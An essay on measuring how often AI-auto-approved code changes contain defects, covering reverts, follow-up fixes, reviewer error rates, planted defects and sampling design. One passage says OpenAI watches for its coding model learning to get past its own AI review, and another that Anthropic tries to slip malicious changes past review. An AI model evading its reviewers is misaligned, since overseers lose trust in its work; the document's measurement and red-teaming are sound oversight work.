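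In open-source code, the gap between AI and human authors is much smaller than tenfold. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged PRs for 90 days and found that projects reverted 11.5% of human PRs, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. Revert rates for the other three agents in the study were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan appears to have counted a revert whenever a later commit to the PR's most-changed file had a revert-style message, so some of these reverts may have undone a different change. As at Intercom, nobody assigned tasks to agents and people at random.

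The other companies' accounts give less data. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports more than 500 AI-approved PRs at the messaging company Customer.io over three months, with no production incidents. That is reassuring about serious failures, but Bates gives no revert rate and no incident rate for the PRs that people approved. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes a system at Ona, which sells coding agents. An AI approves changes that meet six criteria, such as having fewer than 1,000 changed lines and no database migration, and a person then clicks the merge button. The number of merged PRs tripled in four weeks. Stark publishes no data on reverts or incidents, so the account shows only that the system is fast.

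Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, is more careful about a similar system at Assembled, a customer-support software company. In the three weeks after the full launch, gates approved 43% of merges, the revert rate per PR held steady at 0.8%, and weekly bug reports fell by 27%. Wang warns that the window is too short, because customers report bugs late, and that the results come from a rollout rather than a randomised trial. The mix of work had also shifted, with refactoring up 7.5 times. Merged PRs rose to 2.4 times their earlier number, so a steady revert rate means 2.4 times as many reverts.

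In these accounts, several companies have auto-approved hundreds or thousands of low-risk changes without a visible disaster. RADAR's revert and incident rates were also low, though Adams and colleagues, too, decline to call this a causal estimate. The worst fears about the practice therefore look wrong, at least over weeks or months. But most of these companies sell AI products or are proud of their engineering, and a company whose rollout went badly has little reason to write about it.

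### Faults that do not end in a revert

An engineer at the online shop who finds that discounts expire in the wrong time zone will probably not revert the change that caused the fault. It's quicker to have an agent correct two lines and merge the correction, which engineers call fixing forward. The revert count then stays at zero, even though the fault cost customers money.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) measured how often merged PRs in popular open-source projects later needed a bug fix. For each merged PR, they looked for bug-fix PRs that edited at least one of the same files within the next 30 days. A language model then judged whether each fix corrected the earlier change, and it agreed with a human annotator about as well as two annotators had agreed with each other. Of 4,505 merged agent PRs, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had one the model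 confirmed. At that rate, about 30 of Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes would have needed a fix, though low-risk changes at a single company may need far fewer.

Agents' PRs also needed fixes more often than people's, with 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix in the same projects over the same period (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). In 69.6% of cases, the agent that wrote the original change also opened the fix. This gets users a working product sooner, but if gates approve the fix as well, an agent can introduce a fault and repair it without any person learning that the gates let the fault through.

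Reverts and follow-up fixes can even rank agents in different orders:

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% (only 63 PRs) |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% (only 153 PRs) |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Codex has the fewest reverts and the most fixes. The comparison is rough because the two studies select different projects, though both draw on the same large collection of agent PRs. The pattern may arise because teams using Codex prefer to fix faulty changes with new ones instead of reverting them. If so, a company that used reverts to judge its review gates could mistake a team's habits for the quality of its code.

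Companies should count fixes as well as reverts, but that would not end the disagreement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted bug-inducing commits, which are changes that introduced a bug someone later had to fix. In samples of 2,275 merged PRs by agents and 2,275 by people, agents did about as well as people or better. How good agents' code looks compared with people's depends partly on which outcome a researcher counts.

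Some faults also appear only after people have stopped watching for them. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) compared patches developers made with different kinds of tool. Among patches that were later reverted, the median time to revert was 20 days for one kind of tool and about 250 days for another. Wang's figures cover only three weeks and Stark's only four. Vercel's 1,184 low-risk changes represent perhaps a month of work at the repository's usual pace, and Vercel does not say how long it monitored the last of them.

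Security flaws are the clearest case, because a flaw can cause no harm until an attacker finds it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated code scanners before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits in public projects. The commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. In one Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot had written code that pasted a user-supplied table name straight into a database query, which could let an attacker run their own commands, and the code stayed for several weeks. Of all the issues Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, including thousands that were more than nine months old.

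Most of those issues were minor, with 89.3% making code harder to maintain without breaking it. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, although bugs were less common but often severe. A scanner found the issues in both studies, so a company could catch them without a human reader by adding the same scanner to its gates. The stronger reason to read a sample is to catch flaws that no scanner recognises, such as the permission change that lets a reporting tool read every customer's records. These two studies cannot count such flaws.

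### Duplicated code

An agent that doesn't know the shop already has a function for checking expiry dates may write a second one. Both work, so nothing breaks and nobody reverts the change. A year later, an engineer corrects the original function and misses the copy. Technical debt is the extra work that code like this leaves for the next time the team has to change it.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to measure this kind of duplication. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that do similar things, even if their wording differs. A PR's redundancy score is the highest similarity between any function it adds and any function already in the codebase. The average was 0.287 for agents' PRs and 0.153 for people's. A separate analysis of reviewers' comments found less anger and disgust towards agents'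 PRs than towards people's. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful.

The redundancy result comes from 617 PRs in a single project, crewAI. The score takes the highest similarity, so a PR that adds ten functions will tend to score higher than a PR that adds one, even if each function is equally original. This could explain part of the gap. The emotion model was trained on general English, so it may misread technical comments, as the paper acknowledges. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* applies the finding to agent-written code in general, which one project cannot establish. It also gives a plausible reason for concern: agents look for existing code to imitate, so each duplicate becomes a model for more.

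Kraishan, however, found that none of the five agents produced PRs that needed measurably more follow-up work per changed line than people's PRs did, and concluded that the debt many people feared had not appeared within 90 days. But the study counted later commits to the file that each PR changed most, and a duplicate in another file could go unnoticed for much longer. It's too early to say how serious the problem is. If reviewers really don't object to duplicated code, they won't catch it in a sample either unless someone tells them to search for existing versions.

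### Reverts of sound changes

Reverts can also overstate the number of faults. During an outage, engineers may revert everything that merged in the last hour and find the cause afterwards. They also revert working features when plans change. *ReDef* (2025), which used reverts to build a collection of defective code changes, kept 3,164 of 6,257 candidates. It discarded the rest mostly because nobody had stated the reason for the revert clearly enough.

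A large company can tolerate this noise when it compares hundreds of reverts in one month with hundreds in the next. The noise matters more when the comparison rests on only two reverts, as at Vercel, because either could have been a precaution.

Outcomes are therefore useful for detecting problems but give a poor estimate of the escape rate. A company should watch them for every change and stop a rollout when they worsen. A clean record doesn't prove that the company's gates work, because it could also have one for a while if they let through faults that people fix quietly, discover late or never notice.

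### The experiment that would settle it

Random assignment would remove the problem of engineers choosing which of their changes get reviewed. Once the gates had approved a low-risk change, a computer would assign it, with equal probability, either to merge at once or to wait until a colleague had read it. The company would compare the groups as assigned, even if some reviewers only skimmed. It would follow both groups for at least six months and count reverts, incidents and follow-up fixes. Experienced reviewers who didn't know which group a change came from would then read a random sample from each, looking for faults that had not yet caused trouble.

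Such an experiment has to be large. By the standard formula, it would need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.39% to 0.78%. Vercel's repository would take at least seven months to supply them. Incidents are even rarer than reverts. In Meta's test data, the safest half of changes caused incidents at a rate of about 0.04%, and detecting a doubling of that rate would require about 59,000 changes in each group. Meta has enough changes, but at ten minutes per review, reading one group would take almost 10,000 hours, which is the work the company built RADAR to avoid.

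No company appears to have published an experiment in which it removed review from low-risk changes and counted incidents. The nearest is the randomised trial at Meta by Paraspatki and colleagues, which added review to high-risk changes and did not count incidents.

Randomising review is practical. In an earlier trial at Meta, in spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues took changes that authors had sent to a whole team instead of one person, and had a computer assign each change at random to one of the three most suitable reviewers. The trial covered 12,500 authors, and reviews became much faster with no sign that reviewers were rushing. A company that already picks changes at random for people to read after the merge could hold some of them for review before the merge instead.

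## How many defects a reviewer finds

A reviewer who checks a sample of a company's auto-approved changes can make two kinds of error. The reviewer may pass a change that contains a blocking defect, or object to a sound one. The detection rate is the share of defective changes that the reviewer recognises as defective, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer calls defective.

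Suppose reviewers read 1,000 auto-approved changes, 20 of which contain a blocking defect. At a detection rate of 50%, they find 10 of the 20. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they also object to about 10 of the 980 sound changes. They report about 20 defective changes in total, which is the right number even though only half of the changes they report are defective. At a false alarm rate of 3%, they would report about 39, and the gates would appear to let through about twice as many defective changes as they do.

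### Deciding what counts as a defect

Neither rate means much until reviewers agree on what a blocking defect is, and experienced developers often don't. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), two developers with 16 and 7 years of experience rated the severity of issues from code reviews, from 1 (the code's author could leave the issue unfixed and still get approval) to 3 (a showstopper). Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.315, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They gave opposite ratings, a 1 and a 3, to only 5% of the issues, so most of their disagreements involved the middle of the scale, which is where a company has to separate blocking defects from tolerable ones.

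Reviewers also apply different standards depending on who wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 19.4% would block approval of a PR written by a person, and 43.9% would block one written by AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at Microsoft that showed 447 engineers the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label said the author was junior, but a label saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference.

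A reviewer's measured performance can depend heavily on the standard used to label patches correct or wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. They first labeled a patch wrong if it failed a strict set of tests. After the reviews were finished, they rechecked every patch against seven written rules and changed 11 labels. Seven "wrong" patches had failed only because a test looked for a detail that nobody had asked for, such as the name of a helper function. The corrected labels lowered their strongest reviewer's false alarm rate from 17% (5 of 30 correct patches) to 6% (2 of 35), with no change to its reviews.

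Shen and colleagues agreed on their rules before relabelling but after collecting the reviews, which they report as a departure from their plan. A company should write its standard before it draws the first sample. Otherwise, a team that dislikes an escape rate of 3% can decide that half the findings were minor.

A short standard might count a change as defective if the reviewer can describe a realistic situation in which it breaks its stated requirement or exposes data. This includes the online shop's time-zone fault but excludes poor naming and vague unease. The standard also has to settle cases where reasonable people disagree, such as a duplicated function. Shen and colleagues told their reviewers to treat remarks about security as feedback, not as grounds for rejection. A company worried about one-line permission changes would want reviewers to reject changes on security grounds.

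### What people find

Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. They had 29 developers, with a median of ten years' programming experience, review the programs. Without help, the developers found a median of 50% of the issues in a program. More severe issues were no easier to find.

This 50% is at best a rough guide to sampling. The developers read whole programs written by people, while a sample consists of changes, mostly written by agents, to a large codebase. Most of the planted issues made the code harder to maintain without breaking it, although some were real bugs, such as a hexadecimal converter that used base 8. The researchers left out very obvious faults, such as crashes, but the gates also keep many of these out of a sample by stopping changes that crash in testing.

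The researchers also asked each developer to review a different program, starting from a review written by GPT-4. The median was again 50%, even though the AI review already pointed to 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers mostly checked the places the AI had commented on. People who read a sample should therefore write down their own verdict before reading any AI comments on the change, as Tufano and colleagues suggest.

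More recent experiments on code labelled as AI-generated mostly measure how reviewers behave, not how many defects they find. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four files with planted faults. People wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it was labelled, but the length of their eye movements suggested that they scanned it no more closely. The researchers told participants that they would not be scored on how many faults they found.

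Butler and colleagues planted bugs in three of their four pieces of code. Some engineers left no comments even on the code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. They used the number of comments as an outcome but did not report how many bugs the engineers caught.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a sampling reviewer's task. Each of its 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision to a piece of code. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the source as a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

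The AI label therefore doesn't seem to make people much better or worse at catching defects, although 64.9% of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they initially trust AI-authored PRs less. The complexity result suggests that a company should expect detection rates to vary with the kind of change. If reviewers catch 70% of defects in simple changes and 30% in complex ones, a single average will make the complex changes look safer than they are.

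### Rare defects are easier to miss

In an experiment, every program may contain a fault, and the participants probably suspect this. A reviewer of auto-approved changes, however, may read 50 sound ones before reaching a defective one.

People who search images miss more targets when the targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool on a screen cluttered with other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They gave up sooner on each screen when tools were rare.

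The effect could be weaker in code review than in visual search. A visual search takes seconds and needs little reasoning, whereas a reviewer spends minutes working out what a change does. Reviewers also find plenty of smaller things to comment on, so they rarely go long without finding something. But they can also give up early, and after dozens of harmless-looking changes they may be inclined to approve the next one. None of the code-review experiments above varied how rare the defects were, so the size of the effect in code is unknown.

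Detection in the visual task fell from 93% to 70%, a drop of about a quarter. If code reviewers who catch 50% of defects in an experiment had the same proportional drop, they would catch about 38% in a real sample.

### What a rejection means

A company can't reliably avoid these problems by using the accept and reject decisions that maintainers already make. Those decisions are noisy labels, meaning they often differ from the fact they are supposed to record.

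Four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed a benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches were which. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this strictness, the researchers still found that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so this result is weak evidence about current agents. The human baseline is more useful here because it would give a false alarm rate of 32% if every refusal of an already merged patch were a mistake.

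It is probably much lower. Some of the merged patches may have contained real faults, and a project's standards rise over time. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they would normally see. On average they judged the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many refusals were requests for small improvements. Reviewers in a sampling programme should record requests for changes separately from findings of blocking defects.

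Rejections in the wild are harder still to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 PRs by coding agents, 353 of which maintainers had rejected. They looked for the reason in comments, test results and the way each PR was closed:

| Reason for rejection | Share of the 353 rejected PRs |
|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a comment that the change did not work | 35.7% |
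| Workflow, such as a duplicate, a superseded change or inactivity | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

Some of the PRs with no visible reason for rejection were presumably faulty too, so the true share of agent failures lies somewhere between 36% and 69%. The share also varied by agent, from 47.8% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex to 24.2% for Devin, so a count of rejections would make Devin look worse relative to Codex than it was. Sampling only merged changes removes part of this problem, because duplicates and abandoned PRs are rarely merged, but missing reasons remain a problem. A reviewer who marks a sampled change as defective should have to write down the defect so that others can check the verdict later.

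### Automated reviewers

An AI reviewer also has a detection rate and a false alarm rate, and its developers have to trade one against the other. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer OpenAI trained alongside its Codex models. The company accepted somewhat lower recall (another name for the detection rate) to get high precision, meaning that a large share of the reviewer's comments are correct, because engineers stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them with incorrect comments.

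Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a formula. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would cost $100, checking a comment takes $10 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does a further $20 of damage to the engineer's patience and trust. The expected value of a comment is then positive only if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. A reviewer that commented only when the expected value was positive would not report a suspected bug that had a 20% chance of being real. If a change had five such suspected bugs, each independent of the others, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was real (1 − 0.8^5), but the reviewer would report none of them.

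That is reasonable behaviour for a tool that advises people. It becomes risky if a company uses the tool as a gate and treats the absence of comments as approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to do this. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz reports that some people have already begun to rely on the review as verification.

OpenAI's measurements can't establish how often the reviewer is right to leave no comment. The reviewer comments on 36% of the PRs that Codex writes on its own, and authors change the code after 46% of those comments. The second figure gives some idea of precision, but neither measures how many defects the reviewer missed. To measure recall, the researchers used issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so the test set contains no bugs of a kind that the earlier reviewer never noticed. A reviewer could find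 90% of these issues and still miss most defects outside the test set.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a broader test. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects, traced each to the PR that introduced it, and asked AI reviewers to review that PR without telling them it contained a bug. A bug counted as found if one of the reviewer's five most serious comments described it. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Five months earlier, an earlier version of the model had found 47.7%.

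The test included only bugs that people had eventually noticed, either before the merge or after it. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs caught before the merge but only 64.2% of those reported afterwards. This gap matters for sampling because bugs in auto-approved changes resemble the second group, having already got past some form of checking. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on code from inside one large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

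This test gives no false alarm rate, because a reviewer loses nothing by making four useless comments alongside a correct one. Shen and colleagues measured both rates. Their wrong patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, as an auto-approved change passes the tests in a company's gates. They ran three Claude models at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers:

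| Reviewer | Detection rate, low effort | Detection rate, high effort | False alarm rate, low effort | False alarm rate, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% | 6% | 11% |

Even after the relabelling, the detection rates may be too low. The researchers later had Claude Opus 5.5 compare the wrong patches with the original bug reports. It judged that for 32 of the 55 patches, the report did not specify the behaviour that the patch got wrong. If that is right, reviewers were correct to approve some of the patches counted as missed defects. The false alarm rates are also imprecise, since 2 out of 35 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%.

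When defects are rare, even a 6% false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If Opus at high effort reviewed 1,000 changes of which 20 were defective, it would flag about 11 of the defective ones and 56 of the sound ones, so only one flagged change in six would contain a defect.

Small changes to an AI reviewer's prompt can shift both rates. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy versions of more than 700 short programs. The models often rejected correct code, and they misjudged more often when the prompt also asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and current ones may do better, but a company that edits its AI reviewer's prompt should measure both rates again.

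Having the gate's model read the sample would add little, whereas a person would at least make different mistakes. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews and got the same verdict every time, so a model that passed a defective change once will probably pass it again. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get past its own review.

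### Planting known defects

A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by slipping changes with known defects into their queue. An engineer reuses a past change that turned out to contain a blocking defect or writes a new defective change, and the review tool shows it like any other sampled change. The planted change exists only in the review tool, so it can't reach users. If reviewers object to 20 of 40 planted changes because of the known defects, their detection rate is about 50%. Anthropic runs a related test in which it tries to get malicious changes past its own review.

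Forty defects are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. With 20 of 40 found, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 65%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) used an even smaller test, comparing four versions of an AI review pipeline on eight cases with planted defects. An apparent improvement disappeared once the analysis accounted for the fact that defects in the same case are not independent. In a test this small, a version that wins on five cases and loses on none is still not significantly different (p = 0.0625).

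The choice of defects can matter more than their number. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers read functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function calculated a flat-rate tax where the law uses brackets, an error that was visible in the arithmetic. Another estimated an interest rate between two known points with a straight line, where finance uses a logarithmic curve. In all five reviews of that function, the reviewers objected to a sorting assumption but declared the method correct. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how much specialist knowledge a bug required, so a company could get almost any detection rate it wanted by choosing which bugs to plant.

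Past defects from the company's own low tier are probably the fairest choice, and Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a test set from their own repositories. However, even past defects are skewed towards faults that someone could find. The company could add a few defects of the kind it fears most, such as the one-line permission change, to see whether reviewers catch those too. It should report these results separately because it chose those defects by hand.

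Planting also makes defects more common in the queue. If the rarity effect holds for code, reviewers will catch a larger share of defects during the test than they normally would, so the measured detection rate will be slightly too high. But a steady supply of planted defects may keep reviewers alert, which is partly why airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays.

Measuring the false alarm rate requires a different test, using changes that the company is confident are sound, perhaps because several experienced people have checked each one. This test requires a larger sample, because even if reviewers raise no false alarms on 300 sound changes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

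### Comparing two reviewers

When two people review the same changes separately, their results can also be used to estimate how many defects they both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 10 defects and reviewer B finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. B found 4 of A's 10 defects, so B's detection rate is about 40%. If B's 8 defects are 40% of the total, there are about 20 in all:

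estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (10 × 8) / 4 = 20

Together the reviewers found 14 different defects, so about 6 remain undetected. By the same reasoning, A found 4 of B's 8 defects, so A's detection rate is about 50%.

The method needs no planted defects and measures how well reviewers detect real ones. But the estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. With 3 shared defects the estimate would be 27, and with 5 it would be 16. The method also takes a lot of reading. At an escape rate of 2%, two people would each have to read 1,000 changes to come across 20 defects, which at ten minutes per change is about 330 hours of work.

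A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes A's chance of finding a defect does not depend on whether B found it. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious defects. Suppose 10 of the 20 defects are easy and each reviewer catches 80% of them, but only 10% of the 10 hard ones. Each reviewer then finds 9 defects on average, and 6.5 of those are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 12 instead of 20 because it misses most of the hard defects.

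Pairing a person with an AI reviewer would be cheaper and might reduce this overlap, since the two could miss different things. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that some overlap would remain, because their best AI reviewer did better on bugs that people had caught before the merge than on bugs that people had missed. If a person found half of the bugs in that test, the formula would estimate about 90 for every 100 that existed. That error is tolerable, but neither source includes bugs that nobody ever found, so the two-reviewer estimate is best read as a minimum.

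The reviewers must also work without seeing each other's comments, and someone has to confirm each finding before counting it. One reviewer's false alarms almost never match the other's, so unconfirmed findings inflate the total.

### Correcting the escape rate

Once a company knows roughly how often its reviewers are right, it can correct the escape rate they report. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for medical tests, which have the same problem because some sick people test negative and some healthy people test positive.

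The observed rate combines real detections and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Medical statisticians call the detection rate sensitivity. They call one minus the false alarm rate specificity, which is the share of sound changes that a reviewer correctly passes. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

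Suppose reviewers call 2% of a sample defective and catch 50% of real defects. With no false alarms, specificity is 1 and the true rate is 0.02 / 0.5, or 4%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, specificity is 0.99 and the true rate is 0.01 / 0.49, or about 2%. The table gives the true rate for other combinations, always with an observed rate of 2%:

| False alarm rate | Detection rate 30% | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 70% |
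|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same reviewers' report could therefore mean that one auto-approved change in 15 is defective or that none is. A false alarm rate above 2% would produce a negative escape rate, a sign that the company has misjudged its reviewers' accuracy or that chance has played a large part. The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one, because it depends on two error rates that are also uncertain. If reviewers raise no false alarms and catch between 35% and 65% of defects, as in the example of 40 planted changes, an observed rate of 2% could mean a true rate anywhere from 3.1% to 5.7%, before allowing for chance in the sample. Because reviewers miss defects, the company also needs a larger sample to notice a problem at all.

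False alarms are easier to fix than missed defects. If reviewers flag 20 changes out of 1,000, a second experienced person can check all 20 in an afternoon and dismiss the flags on sound changes. That person needs enough time, because findings about code that someone else maintains are hard to judge. Trębacz once spent an hour on a comment from OpenAI's reviewer before realising that it was right.

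The second check can't recover defects the first reviewer missed, and it may discard a few real ones. If it confirms 90% of the real defects the first reviewer found, a detection rate of 50% falls to 45%. A company that confirms 10 defects in 1,000 changes should therefore estimate an escape rate of about 2.2% (0.01 / 0.45), more than twice the 1% it confirmed.

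## How to draw the sample

Reviewers' verdicts, once corrected for mistakes, give the escape rate among the changes they read. Whether that rate is a fair estimate for the thousands of changes nobody read depends on how the company chose which changes to review.

Engineers use the word "sampling" for at least three practices. Some teams read the changes that look suspicious, perhaps because an AI reviewer's comments on them were tentative. Others read whatever they have time for, which tends to be short changes to code they know. In random sampling, a computer draws the changes, and the company knows each change's chance of being drawn. Only random sampling lets the company make estimates about the changes nobody read.

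Suppose a company's gates approve 10,000 changes in a month. Of these, 9,000 are low-risk, and 0.5% of them (45) contain a blocking defect. The other 1,000 are medium-risk, and 5% of them (50) do. The true escape rate is 0.95%. Assume reviewers make no mistakes. If they read 300 medium-risk changes because those look suspicious, they find about 15 defects and estimate the escape rate at about 5%. If they read 300 low-risk changes because those are quick, they find one or two and estimate it at about 0.5%.

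*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a sample's results establish about the remaining items unless the sample is random. If people read 300 of 10,000 changes and find 5 defective ones, the other 9,700 could all be sound or all be defective, so the total could be anything from 5 to 9,705. A random draw narrows this range because it rarely picks a group that differs much from the rest. The paper studies language models' answers to exam questions, and it warns that auditors who concentrate on answers the model was unsure of can miss errors among the confident ones. Reviewers who concentrate on changes the gate was unsure of could likewise miss the online shop's time-zone fault if the gate confidently approved it.

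Reading suspicious changes is still worthwhile because it finds more defects per hour, but the company has to keep those findings out of its estimate of the escape rate.

### Which changes are eligible

The estimate covers only changes the computer could have drawn, so the company needs a complete list of its auto-approved changes. At Meta, for instance, the list would have to include the output of deterministic codemods, which merges without anyone reading the individual changes.

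Adams and colleagues report that human-authored changes that pass RADAR's strictest checks skip even deferred review. The deferred reviews therefore leave a gap: they provide no information about the escape rate among those changes, which most need an estimate because no person reads them.

Changes that engineers have already reverted should stay on the list, because they include some of the gates' clearest failures. Changes that a colleague approved at the author's request belong on a separate list.

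### One PR or the whole task

Agents often split a task across several PRs. Suppose an agent at the online shop builds a refund page. One PR adds a function that issues refunds and relies on other code to check the customer's identity first. Another adds a page that calls the function without checking. Each PR looks reasonable alone, but together they let anyone claim a refund.

A reviewer who reads the whole task is more likely to notice this. The disadvantage is that defects cluster within tasks, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the mistake in every PR. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect. For tasks of equal size it is:

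design effect = 1 + (PRs per task − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how much more alike PRs from the same task are than PRs from different tasks. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if PRs from the same task always get the same verdict. With 5 PRs per task and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so reading 300 PRs from 60 tasks is about as informative as reading 136 PRs drawn individually.

A reasonable compromise is to draw single PRs and let the reviewer open the rest of the task. The company then needs a rule for counting each defect only once. It could assign each defect to the PR whose merge completed it. In the refund example, that is whichever of the two PRs merged second.

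### Before or after the merge

The company can hold each sampled change until someone has read it, or let it merge and have someone read it afterwards. Holding changes prevents little harm, because in the example month a sample of 300 contains about 3 of the 95 defects and the other 92 merge anyway. It also adds little delay on average. If each held change waited 29 hours, as the average PR at Vercel once did, the average delay across all 10,000 changes would be 52 minutes.

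Reviewing after the merge delays nobody, but reviewers may know how the change turned out. They may read less critically if the change has run for two weeks without complaint, and they will search until they find the fault if it caused an outage. Reviewing within a day or two of the merge reduces this bias.

Meta delays bot-written changes before they merge, which suggests a middle course. A company could draw its sample when the delay starts, and a quick enough reviewer could stop a faulty change before it merges. The company should still count that change as an escape, because the gates had approved it.

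### Who reads the sample

Anthropic's Claude Code team, which makes the company's coding agent, leaves style, bugs and tests mostly to AI review. In *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026), the team's director of engineering still wants domain experts to review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, where a system has to decide whom or what to trust. Sampled changes need the same expertise, because the one-line permission change looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know who uses the reporting tool.

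Busy experts may leave some of the sample unread. If reviewers finish 240 of 300 changes and find 4 defects, the rate is 1.7%, provided that the 60 unread changes resemble the others. If reviewers skipped 60 long and difficult changes, those changes could contain more defects than the other 240 combined. Replacing them with easier changes would bias the sample toward what people had time to review. The company should instead pass each unread change to another qualified reviewer and report how many remain unread.

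Having an AI reviewer judge all 10,000 changes, while people check just enough of its verdicts to correct for its errors, may not reduce the number of human checks. Choi and colleagues tested this approach on multiple-choice questions, with eight models judging one another's answers. It would have needed fewer human checks than a plain random sample in only 6 of 56 pairings, even under assumptions that favoured the AI judge. On questions with images, it never needed fewer. Many judges looked accurate because most answers were correct, but they accepted too many wrong ones. A judge of auto-approved code would face the same problem, since nearly all the changes are sound. Stronger judges could do better, and code differs from exam questions, so a company would have to run its own comparison.

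### What the reviewer sees

Every change in the sample has passed the gates, so reviewers know the gates' verdict before they open a change. To hide that verdict, the company can mix in planted defects and changes that the gates sent to a person, and leave both out of the estimate. The review tool should also hide the tier, the risk score and any AI comments until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, since developers in an experiment by Tufano and colleagues mostly looked where the AI had commented.

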